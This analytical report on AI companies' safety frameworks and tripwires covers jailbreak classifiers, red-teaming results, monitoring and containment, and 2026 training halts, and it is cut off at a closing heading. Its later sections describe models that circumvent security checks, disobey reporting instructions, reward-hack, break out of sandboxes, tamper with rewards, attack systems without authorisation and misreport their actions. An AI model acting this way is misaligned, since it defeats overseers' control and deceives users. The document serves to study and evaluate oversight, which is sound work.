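OpenAI has also begun to publish examples of misbehaviour. In September 2026, it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. These reports give outsiders evidence about whether training works, but a duty to report a problem is weaker than a duty to solve it before continuing.

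### Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels

Google DeepMind calls its tripwires Critical Capability Levels. For misuse, they cover weapons, cyberattacks and, since version 3.0, harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case and releases the model only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The company also recommends a security level for each tripwire, based on RAND's scale, with stricter levels for models that could automate AI research.

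In February 2025, Google DeepMind introduced two levels of "instrumental reasoning" to address misalignment. Instrumental reasoning means working out how to get round human control in pursuit of a goal. At the first level, a model understands enough about its situation, and can be stealthy enough, that without further protections the company can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The suggested protection is an automated monitor that flags signs of deception in the model's written reasoning. At the second level, a model could undermine control even with that monitor in place. Google DeepMind described protections for this level as a matter for further research.

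The first level requires no progress on alignment. A model with bad intentions could satisfy the condition as long as the monitor could see its reasoning. A company could also avoid the level altogether by showing that its model lacked the necessary stealth. At the second level, a developer would need something better than this monitoring, but the framework defines only the capability threshold and has not settled what developers must do when a model reaches it.

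Version 3.0 added a requirement that partly fills the gap. If a model reaches one of the levels for automating AI research, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case before large-scale internal use, as well as before release. The company gave misalignment as one reason, since a model involved in AI development could act without anyone directing it to. A weak safety case could therefore delay internal use, which is valuable to the company. But the company decides for itself whether the safety case is good enough, and can base it on monitoring.

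### Comparing the conditions

The table compares the three companies' main commitments. The rows for OpenAI follow its Frontier Governance Framework, since the Preparedness Framework is under revision.

| Developer | Danger | Tripwire | Condition | If the condition isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misuse | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, access controls, red-teaming | No set pause; must report departures from the practices it has described |
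| Anthropic | Security | The weapons thresholds; automated AI research | ASL-3 controls; ambitious security research once AI automates research | Delay only past the AI research threshold, and only in two competitive situations |
| Anthropic | Misalignment | Plausible sabotage; automated AI research | Report on capabilities, propensities and monitoring; alignment assessments once AI automates research | No set pause for sabotage; the same limited delay past the AI research threshold |
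| OpenAI | Misuse | Tiers for weapons and cyberattacks | Reduce remaining risk to an acceptable level | No deployment |
| OpenAI | Security | None of its own | Encryption, access controls, staff screening, outside tests | None stated |
| OpenAI | Misalignment | Loss-of-control tiers, mostly exploratory | Reduce remaining risk to an acceptable level | No deployment |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Adequate safety case | No release |
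| Google DeepMind | Security | The misuse and AI research levels | Recommended level on RAND's scale | No fixed halt |
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment | Two levels of instrumental reasoning; AI research levels | Monitoring at the first reasoning level, open at the second; safety case for AI research | No release or large internal deployment without a safety case at the AI research levels |

The contrast between misuse and misalignment is sharpest at Anthropic, because it names so many of its protections against weapons. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the formal condition is similar for both dangers, and the imbalance arises because a classifier is much easier to test than a model's aims.

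Vagueness is also common outside the parts on misalignment. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, as well as governance. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

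Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to look systematically for unknown risks. The study came before Anthropic's version 3, so it doesn't measure the effect of that rewrite, and it wasn't designed to compare misuse with misalignment. But its low scores suggest that on misuse, too, a company could often satisfy its framework by judging for itself that it had done enough.

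### What European and Californian law adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model to assess four risks, including loss of control. It lists misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes of loss of control. Signatories must define tiers of risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must not go ahead until they have reduced it.

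Under the code, developers should also consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and protect against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company or commit sabotage. This goes further on misalignment than a framework that measures only capabilities. But developers set their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, subject to scrutiny by the EU's AI Office, and may choose how to reduce the risk. A signatory could rely on monitoring and containment if it could defend them as sufficient.

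California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such incidents can include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

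The law penalises a company for breaking its own published framework, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify what evidence of alignment a developer must have. A company that promises only to monitor and report therefore has to do little more than that. Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to serve as that document, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in a compliance framework separate from its RSP. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a state regulator would have little to enforce on internal deployment, where Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to appear first.

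## Have tripwires changed what safety teams work on?

Tripwires have changed what safety teams work on at Anthropic. The conditions for ASL-3 led researchers to build classifiers that they probably wouldn't have prioritised otherwise, and led the security team to focus more on protecting the model weights. What alignment research lost is less clear. An alignment team did some of this work, but the person best placed to know doesn't say what the team would have done instead. Other companies disclose less, so the evidence about them is mostly indirect.

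ASL-3 is the best-documented case because Anthropic has put its protections into use and described them in detail. Anthropic's report divides them into deployment safeguards against universal jailbreaks and security measures to keep the weights from non-state attackers. A universal jailbreak is a way to get a model to answer most questions in a dangerous subject, even though its developer has tried to block those answers. Neither category requires evidence about the model's own aims.

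### Classifiers that block weapons advice

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many different questions, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. An attack that works once or twice is therefore much less useful to a novice than one that works nearly every time.

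The classifiers are language models. To train them, developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't learned to refuse then writes requests and answers of both kinds. The developers translate and reword these examples, add harmless material and model-generated jailbreak attempts, and train the classifiers on the result. If a new danger appears, they can amend the list and generate new examples.

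One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the main model produces it. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on human attackers. They invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400). Nobody beat the classifiers on all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When answers needed about the same detail as an unprotected model's, no participant succeeded on more than six.

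The prototype achieved this partly by refusing many more harmless requests than later versions did. The researchers then trained a more practical version to block advice on chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on jailbreaks kept out of its training. The classifiers cut the share of these attempts that got through from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and use 23.7 percent more computing power. The strong result against human attackers and the low rate of extra refusals therefore come from different versions. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

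A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. After finding weaknesses in the older design, they had a single classifier judge each answer together with the request that led to it. This took about 50 percent more compute, so they added a lighter check that screens every exchange first and sends on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. It adds very little compute because the model has already produced that activity while answering.

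The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as high-risk if it got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The costs are calculated from the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues reported.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Amount of testing | Running cost (older design = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 queries | 1 |
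| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 queries | 1.5 |
| Cheap check, then a fuller one | 5 | 569,000 queries | 0.28 |
| Final version, with probes | Lowest rate of the four | Over 1,700 hours | Under 0.04 |

Testers found two high-risk attacks in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. With so few attacks, luck may account for part of the improvement, so this isn't strong evidence of progress by itself. The drop in flagged exchanges is clearer, from the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported to 0.05 percent for the final version in a trial on real traffic. No red-teamer found an attack on the final version that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

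Visible gains like these make extra staff easy to justify, and the work continued after Anthropic first met its condition, with the second paper appearing eight months after the company activated ASL-3. About half of its 29 authors also wrote the first. An author list doesn't show how much time each person gave, but the overlap suggests that researchers who join such a project may stay for more than one deadline.

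Some of this work could also help with misalignment. Sharma and colleagues suggested that developers could adapt the classifiers to misaligned models by rewriting the constitution. This would give a company another way to catch bad behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether the model had the intended aims.

### Limits on outbound data

The best-known ASL-3 security measure limits how fast data can leave a company's internal network. Because model weights are so large, a thief needs a long time to copy them out, and security systems can detect the unusual traffic and block the transfer. For example, a one-terabyte file takes more than nine days to leave over a connection limited to ten megabits per second.

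When it activated the protections, Anthropic described the limits as work in progress. It expected eventually to set them so low that even an attacker who had otherwise taken over its systems would find it very difficult to finish before anyone noticed. Other ASL-3 measures include requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions and controlling what software runs on employees' computers.

Anthropic called the limits on outbound data a "forcing function" for understanding how data leaves its systems, and said that this had improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. The limits apply no matter who is doing the copying, so they would also slow down a model that tried to send out its own weights. They therefore protect against one consequence of misalignment, but they don't change the model's aims.

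### Who did the work

Anthropic reported "a surge of effort" on security in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a year before it activated ASL-3. About 8 percent of its employees were working on security or related areas, and it expected that share to grow. It named three teams that were developing the ASL-3 standard: Security, Trust and Safety, and Alignment Science.

Under the policy, Alignment Science also worked with the Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, to work out which capabilities should require ASL-3. The two teams helped build tests for those capabilities with the Finetuning and Alignment Stress Testing teams. Anthropic wrote that the policy had helped frame its discussions about headcount, and that many teams' objectives in the preceding months connected directly to it.

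So an alignment team was doing gated work well before the deadline. Anthropic didn't say what share of the team's time this took. The 8 percent figure doesn't measure what alignment lost either, because it includes security engineers who might never have done alignment research, and because Anthropic expected its models to attract more interest from thieves as they became more valuable.

The duties of Alignment Science also point to the work of testing, which an argument about classifiers and security can miss. Someone has to design the tests for a tripwire, run them and interpret the results. Anthropic found this laborious. Trials that compare people using a model with people using a search engine take a long time, and tests of autonomous behaviour need realistic computing environments with their own safeguards. Some of this work is relevant to misalignment because it tested whether a model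 could act on its own, but in Hubinger's terms those tests were capability evaluations rather than safety evaluations.

### Karnofsky's testimony

The most direct evidence about motives comes from Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of tripwires, then advised Anthropic on its policy and joined the company full-time in January 2025. He led the writing of version 3.0 of the policy. On the day Anthropic released it in February 2026, he published *responsible scaling policy v3*, his own assessment of the old policy.

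Karnofsky believes the RSP made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks in the subjects it covered. He wrote that researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers "largely because the RSP created pressure" for this resistance. But he thought much of the achievement was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap and reliable. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure partners selling access to the models used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous.

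If most of the hours came from product engineers and people who deal with customers, alignment research lost less time than the size of the project would suggest. The RSP may have taken more time from product development than from alignment.

In a footnote, Karnofsky conceded that "it's not obvious that this was better" than what the researchers would otherwise have done. He was inclined to think it a good choice, because it was relatively quick and he likes projects with tangibly useful results. Elsewhere he wrote that he was "pretty uncertain" whether jailbreak resistance was worth all the effort it received. He also asked whether it might be better for a model to be somewhat resistant across many topics than highly resistant on a few.

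That last alternative is also work on misuse, so Karnofsky's concession supports the claim that a tripwire redirected researchers, but doesn't establish that it took them from alignment. He came closer to the critics' argument when he warned more generally that safety-minded people inside companies often do much of the work that RSPs create, and risk being diverted from "what should be their top priorities".

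He called the effect on security mixed. The push for ASL-3 built up Anthropic's security capacity, which he welcomed, and he thought the limits on outbound data were "a pretty good bet". But he worried that the company had concentrated on protecting model weights and underinvested in the many small improvements that would protect it against a wider range of threats. He accepted some responsibility because he had once encouraged the emphasis on weights.

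Staff also disagreed about what the security condition meant. Some believed that Anthropic was trying to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thought unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the condition didn't cover theft by such insiders, and he believed that Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without the limits on outbound data. If he is right, the condition led people to put a good deal of effort into limits it didn't require. That effort displaced ordinary security work rather than alignment research.

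### What happened when the next level looked out of reach

The ASL-4 conditions had a different effect. Anthropic hadn't spelled them out, but Karnofsky thought people generally took them to require security against state-backed attackers, and perhaps similarly strong resistance to jailbreaks. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the conditions by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

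He wrote that the urgency of the ASL-3 effort disappeared. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope they wouldn't have to meet the standard soon. This is some evidence that a condition attracts effort only if people think effort will make a difference.

The condition also affected how Anthropic judged its models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of these lines, its own policy would require a slowdown or pause that Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capabilities, or that protections were on track. GovAI similarly said that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would be so damaging to the company.

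Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the pressure would affect judgments on which reasonable people could disagree.

Karnofsky has a stake in both his praise and his criticism of the old RSP, because he helped create the idea and had been urging the policy's replacement since February 2025. His employer also benefits if readers accept that its stricter commitments were a mistake. His claim about why researchers built the classifiers is the most trustworthy, since others had recorded it before the argument over version 3.0. Sharma and colleagues stated in January 2025 that they did the work as part of Anthropic's RSP commitments, and the company's 2024 post described plans to expand classifier research for ASL-3. His account of the pressure on risk assessment has less independent support, and it is one of the main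 arguments for dropping the promise to pause.

He also doubted that staff were motivated mainly by the threat of a pause. In his experience, the old policy never made them sacrifice everything else to its goals. It worked mostly because everyone knew leadership had publicly committed to a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance from colleagues. He thought embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews could provide much of the same incentive. If so, the reward for gated work was smaller than the value of being allowed to continue, and alignment staff would have felt less pull toward that work than a model based on that value predicts.

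### How much do the classifiers hinder a determined attacker?

Whether the effort was well spent depends partly on how well the classifiers work, and commenters on Karnofsky's post disagreed about this. One believed that about ten hours of effort would get past the protections on essentially any model. The commenter argued that anyone serious about building a biological weapon would spend far longer on the rest of the project, so the classifiers were a minor inconvenience and Karnofsky shouldn't have listed them as a success. The commenter called this view tentative, formed after perhaps five hours' thought.

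Another commenter replied that the example behind this estimate concerned a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections explicitly didn't cover at the time. One of the people responsible for the example confirmed the mistake. Their group later found a way past the biological protections too, after about 40 hours of work. They reported it, and Anthropic fixed the weakness.

The red-teaming results of Cunningham and colleagues are similar in magnitude. The red-teamers were skilled and knew what they were looking for. Four attacks on the older design got answers to every target question at half the detail of an unprotected model, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. The only comparable attack on the single-classifier design took 100 hours.

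Attackers face other obstacles besides the time required. Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and one commenter pointed out that these give the company's monitoring more chances to detect the attacker. Another doubted that a novice could tell a correct recipe from a plausible but useless one. Jailbreaking can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. The drops differed enough that they expected attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

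The classifiers therefore seem to offer real protection against the inexperienced person in Karnofsky's original example, but much less against a skilled team with a few weeks to spare. A published universal jailbreak would remove much of this difference, because a novice could copy it. The commenters knew of no such jailbreak that was easy to develop, and mentioned one from the UK's AI Security Institute that had taken many months of work.

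### Counting people and papers

One commenter in the same discussion had the impression that the RSP had guided most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025, and that almost half of all AI safety talent worked at the company. The commenter also believed that the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had focused mainly on developing such policies in 2024. If so, a few tripwires would have directed much of the world's safety research.

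The reply was that this didn't sound "remotely right". The RSP had given a lot of safety work an organising framework, but that work might still have made sense without it. A team might list an interpretability project under an RSP objective because managers asked every team to do so, without changing the project. Counting projects that mention the policy would therefore overstate its effect.

The commenters also argued about METR, which had drawn people into testing models for dangerous capabilities. The critic estimated that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had gone to plans based on conditional commitments. A participant who cares about hiring at METR answered that only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety just before joining. Someone else listed 14 staff members with earlier ties to the field and thought they would probably have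 done related work elsewhere. The first participant replied that many of the 14 had been students, grantmakers or part-time contributors, and said they could name 30 people at Anthropic with earlier technical safety experience.

These are rough guesses by people with strong opinions, and they don't separate alignment from other safety work. But they are relevant to how much the rest of the field loses when companies hire its alignment researchers. Even here the tripwire isn't the only explanation. One participant pointed out that interest in testing dangerous capabilities came before if-then commitments, and that such tests have other uses.

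Published research can be counted more reliably, but it is a narrower measure. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated from January 2022 to July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams identified three approaches on which the companies had published little or nothing, and didn't expect the companies to gain much more reason to pursue them. The three are the study of models that researchers deliberately make misaligned, the safety of groups of interacting AI systems, and the design of systems that are safe by construction.

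All three could involve fundamental alignment research, so their absence is consistent with the critics' worry. But most of the study period came before any company had to meet demanding conditions, and the study ended ten months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so it is best treated as a baseline. Sorting papers from 2025 and 2026 in the same way could show whether the mix had changed. Even then, companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security or misuse protections, so a count of papers would tend to understate the work that tripwires are supposed to favour.

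Reorganisations are easier to observe than how staff spend their hours, but their causes are often unclear. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had not yet applied its stronger safeguards against biological weapons to any model, so a tripwire is an unlikely explanation. Leike moved to Anthropic and co-wrote both classifier papers. His work on them doesn't show that a tripwire took him away from alignment, because he had left his previous alignment team over a dispute about commercial priorities.

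The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index helps show which companies have fuller frameworks, but linking a framework to staffing would require knowing how each company's teams changed as it adopted stricter conditions. A company could improve its safeguards by hiring new people or by moving staff from alignment research, and it would be hard to tell from outside which it had done.

### The promise that companies kept least

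Bengio and colleagues cited a study which found that, of the promises AI companies had made to the White House, weight security was the one they had kept least. This suggests that commitments do not reliably draw effort towards weight security.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined sixteen companies that had agreed to eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. For the security of model weights, they checked whether a company had described its cybersecurity practices for the weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it.

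Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each scoring on two of the three questions. The average was 17 percent, compared with 53 percent across all commitments. (The paper also gives the weight-security average as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) Anthropic was the only company to indicate that it had a programme against insider threats.

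This finding is weaker evidence against the critics than it first appears. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had made public by the end of 2024, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero. They acknowledged that disclosing everything about their security could make companies less secure. Some of the companies mostly don't develop their own models, so they have few weights to protect. Two researchers independently scored the same evidence and agreed only about three-quarters of the time before they discussed their differences.

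The White House promises also weren't tripwires. A company that neglected them could keep training and releasing models, and nobody had set up a way to check. Weak results under those promises don't show that a condition with consequences would fail too. Such conditions may even help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published safety frameworks by the end of 2024, and all three scored above zero. Of the other 13 companies, only Microsoft and Amazon scored above zero. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had some of the most valuable models, so theft would have been a serious concern for them under any policy.

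The study does rule out the idea that every public pledge about security absorbs a company's safety effort. Anthropic's outbound limits came from a named standard, an approaching threshold and managers who expected the company to meet the standard.

### Separating the tripwire from other causes

Companies have reasons besides tripwires to work on misuse and security. They want to keep their models from competitors and avoid headlines about a chatbot that helped a terrorist. Laws may require protections. Researchers may also prefer projects with measurable results, as Wentworth suspected of alignment researchers in general.

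The commercial explanation is strong for Anthropic's security work. The model weights are among the company's most valuable assets, and it would need to protect them even without an RSP, though perhaps with different measures. The commercial explanation is weaker for the classifiers, which made the 2025 system nearly a quarter more expensive to run and annoyed some paying customers in order to block a narrow class of information that few customers wanted. Karnofsky remarked that this was an odd goal for a business, and he had the strong impression that Anthropic prioritized it because of the RSP. The law can't easily explain the classifiers either, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 before the EU published its code of practice and before California's law took effect. The company may have anticipated such rules, but its researchers cited the RSP.

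Comparing protections on different subjects within the same company would test this further. Suppose customers and journalists would be equally alarmed by advice on two kinds of weapon, but the tripwire covers only one of them. If reputation drives the work, protections should be about equally strong for both, but if the tripwire drives it, those on the covered subject should be much harder to get past. In one small example, the group that mistook the scope of ASL-3 needed more work to get past the biological protections than the ten hours originally estimated for the chemical example, which the tripwire did not cover. A proper test would give the same red team equal time on each subject.

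To find out whether work on classifiers prompted by tripwires takes staff time away from alignment research, researchers would need to compare how staff are assigned across companies. They could choose two developers with similar products, revenues and legal duties, only one of which is approaching a tripwire, and track how the number of people working on alignment changes at each. The difference between the two changes would be an estimate of the tripwire's effect.

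Such a study would have to record the number of people working on alignment as well as their share of safety staff. For example, if the company near the tripwire expanded its safety staff from 100 to 150 while the proportion working on alignment fell from 50 to 40 percent, its alignment staff would still grow from 50 to 60. If the other company's alignment staff grew from 50 to 65 over the same period, the first company may have added five fewer alignment researchers because of the tripwire. Comparing only shares would make that shortfall look larger, and counting only the first company's alignment staff would miss it.

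In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's promise to pause whenever protections weren't ready, while OpenAI's framework still tied deployment to safeguards. This difference allows a rare comparison. If the threat of a pause had been keeping people on gated work, more of them should have moved to alignment at Anthropic than at OpenAI over the following months. If Karnofsky is right that public goals and performance reviews mattered more, little would have changed, because Anthropic still promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections. The comparison is useful only until July 2026, when security incidents gave both companies new reasons to move staff. An auditor would need monthly staffing figures for each project from about early 2025 to June 2026, including where new staff came from and what they had worked on before.

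## Has evidence of misalignment ever halted a training run or a release?

Evidence of misalignment halted training runs or releases several times in 2026. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training because a model had begun to game its rewards. In September, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release the next month, after tests showed the model exceeding its instructions and misreporting its actions. No misuse or security tripwire forced either decision, so concerns about misalignment can also hold developers back.

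Critics can still ask what the companies worked on during the halts. Some of the work was monitoring, which means watching a model's reasoning and actions closely enough to stop it. Some was isolation, which limits the computers and networks a model can reach. Both can contain a model with harmful aims without changing those aims. The rest was alignment work, nearly all of it applied.

### OpenAI withdraws a model from its own staff

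OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) disclosed that the company had paused staff access to an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round. OpenAI had told it to report some results only inside the company, but it followed conflicting instructions in the task and published the results. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and got round a security check that had blocked it. It openly described what it was doing, both to the user and in its written reasoning.

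No tripwire caused this pause. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed the behaviour, which the company found by monitoring a small group of users. Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it, and made sessions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

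To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test is good evidence about known failures, but the model had caused trouble by failing in ways nobody had tested for. OpenAI concluded that limited access could return, and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

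### The hold on OpenAI's largest training run

In August, OpenAI slowed down because of both an incident and a written tripwire. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

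On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described two halts. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

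Much of the work was isolation. OpenAI put stronger barriers around code written by models, cut more of its research computers off from the internet and removed vulnerable shared services. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to its most capable models. For alignment, it improved the models that score behaviour during training to catch unsafe conduct more often, and trained models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. Some of the experiments that had to wait for secure computers were presumably alignment research, since OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to them.

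OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a different explanation for the hold. OpenAI wrote that it had been raising its safety and security standards for the training environment, and that it restarted once the new requirements were in place. The same post reported encouraging alignment results for Astra, but the run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI didn't say what evidence about their alignment had satisfied it.

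Some of the results came from "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model with a forbidden shortcut and which OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Astra's improvement on the honeypot tests evidently didn't carry over to every other setting.

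Astra is still the closest example of a written tripwire that made alignment a condition of continuing. OpenAI decided that safeguards at the Critical level had to prevent harm from a misaligned model as well as from malicious users, and it applied this requirement to both development and release. A tripwire for cyber capability therefore led to some alignment work.

The company then judged its own safeguards sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

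### Anthropic's faulty training environments

Anthropic's pause in the summer also followed incidents. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside test environment had an internet connection it shouldn't have had. In a separate test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's operational security and two faults in the models. The models seemed to explain away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

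Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments (the tasks, tools and scoring that a model trains with) for several weeks. The company told Axios that the training pauses were meant to give it time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It built a classifier to detect attempts to escape, and adapted the version used in training so that models wouldn't learn to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a newer classifier.

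Anthropic decided for itself when to resume, while planning an independent review of the incidents with METR. Its public statements show why a review would help. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, although the pause in Anthropic's own training environments was probably already under way.

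The company's disclosures about earlier months are better evidence that misalignment can interrupt training. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned none. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward intended for honesty. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. Routine monitoring led to this decision, without a tripwire or an outside incident.

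By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than people could rule on the ones its automated review flagged. Some runs had also accidentally trained models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to conceal it. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

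The LessWrong essay *Anthropic has some alignment problems* treats the summer pause as a reaction to what the environments were teaching the models. That explanation fits the April freeze better, because Anthropic used the summer pause mainly to add monitoring.

Anthropic also tested how much the faulty environments mattered by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then placing it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. It would also tamper with its own rewards, and would give advice on biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several public Claude models didn't misbehave as much.

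Developers learn more from this about where misaligned behaviour comes from than they do by correcting one fault at a time. It is closer to fundamental research than most of the work done during the halts. But the researchers could recognise the bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how to check a model whose work they can't judge.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced in late September that it wouldn't because of the model's behaviour in internal tests. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

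Jain described a standard of behaviour rather than a tripwire. Part of the difficulty was that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and a model that keeps going is also more likely to go beyond what its user authorised. OpenAI planned to find out why the model had got worse at staying within limits and to continue refining it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In November the company cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

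This is the most direct case of alignment tests stopping a release. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if customers couldn't see the fault. People who give an agent long tasks want it to stay within its instructions and report truthfully, so OpenAI had both a commercial reason and a safety reason to fix these faults.

### The halts that followed

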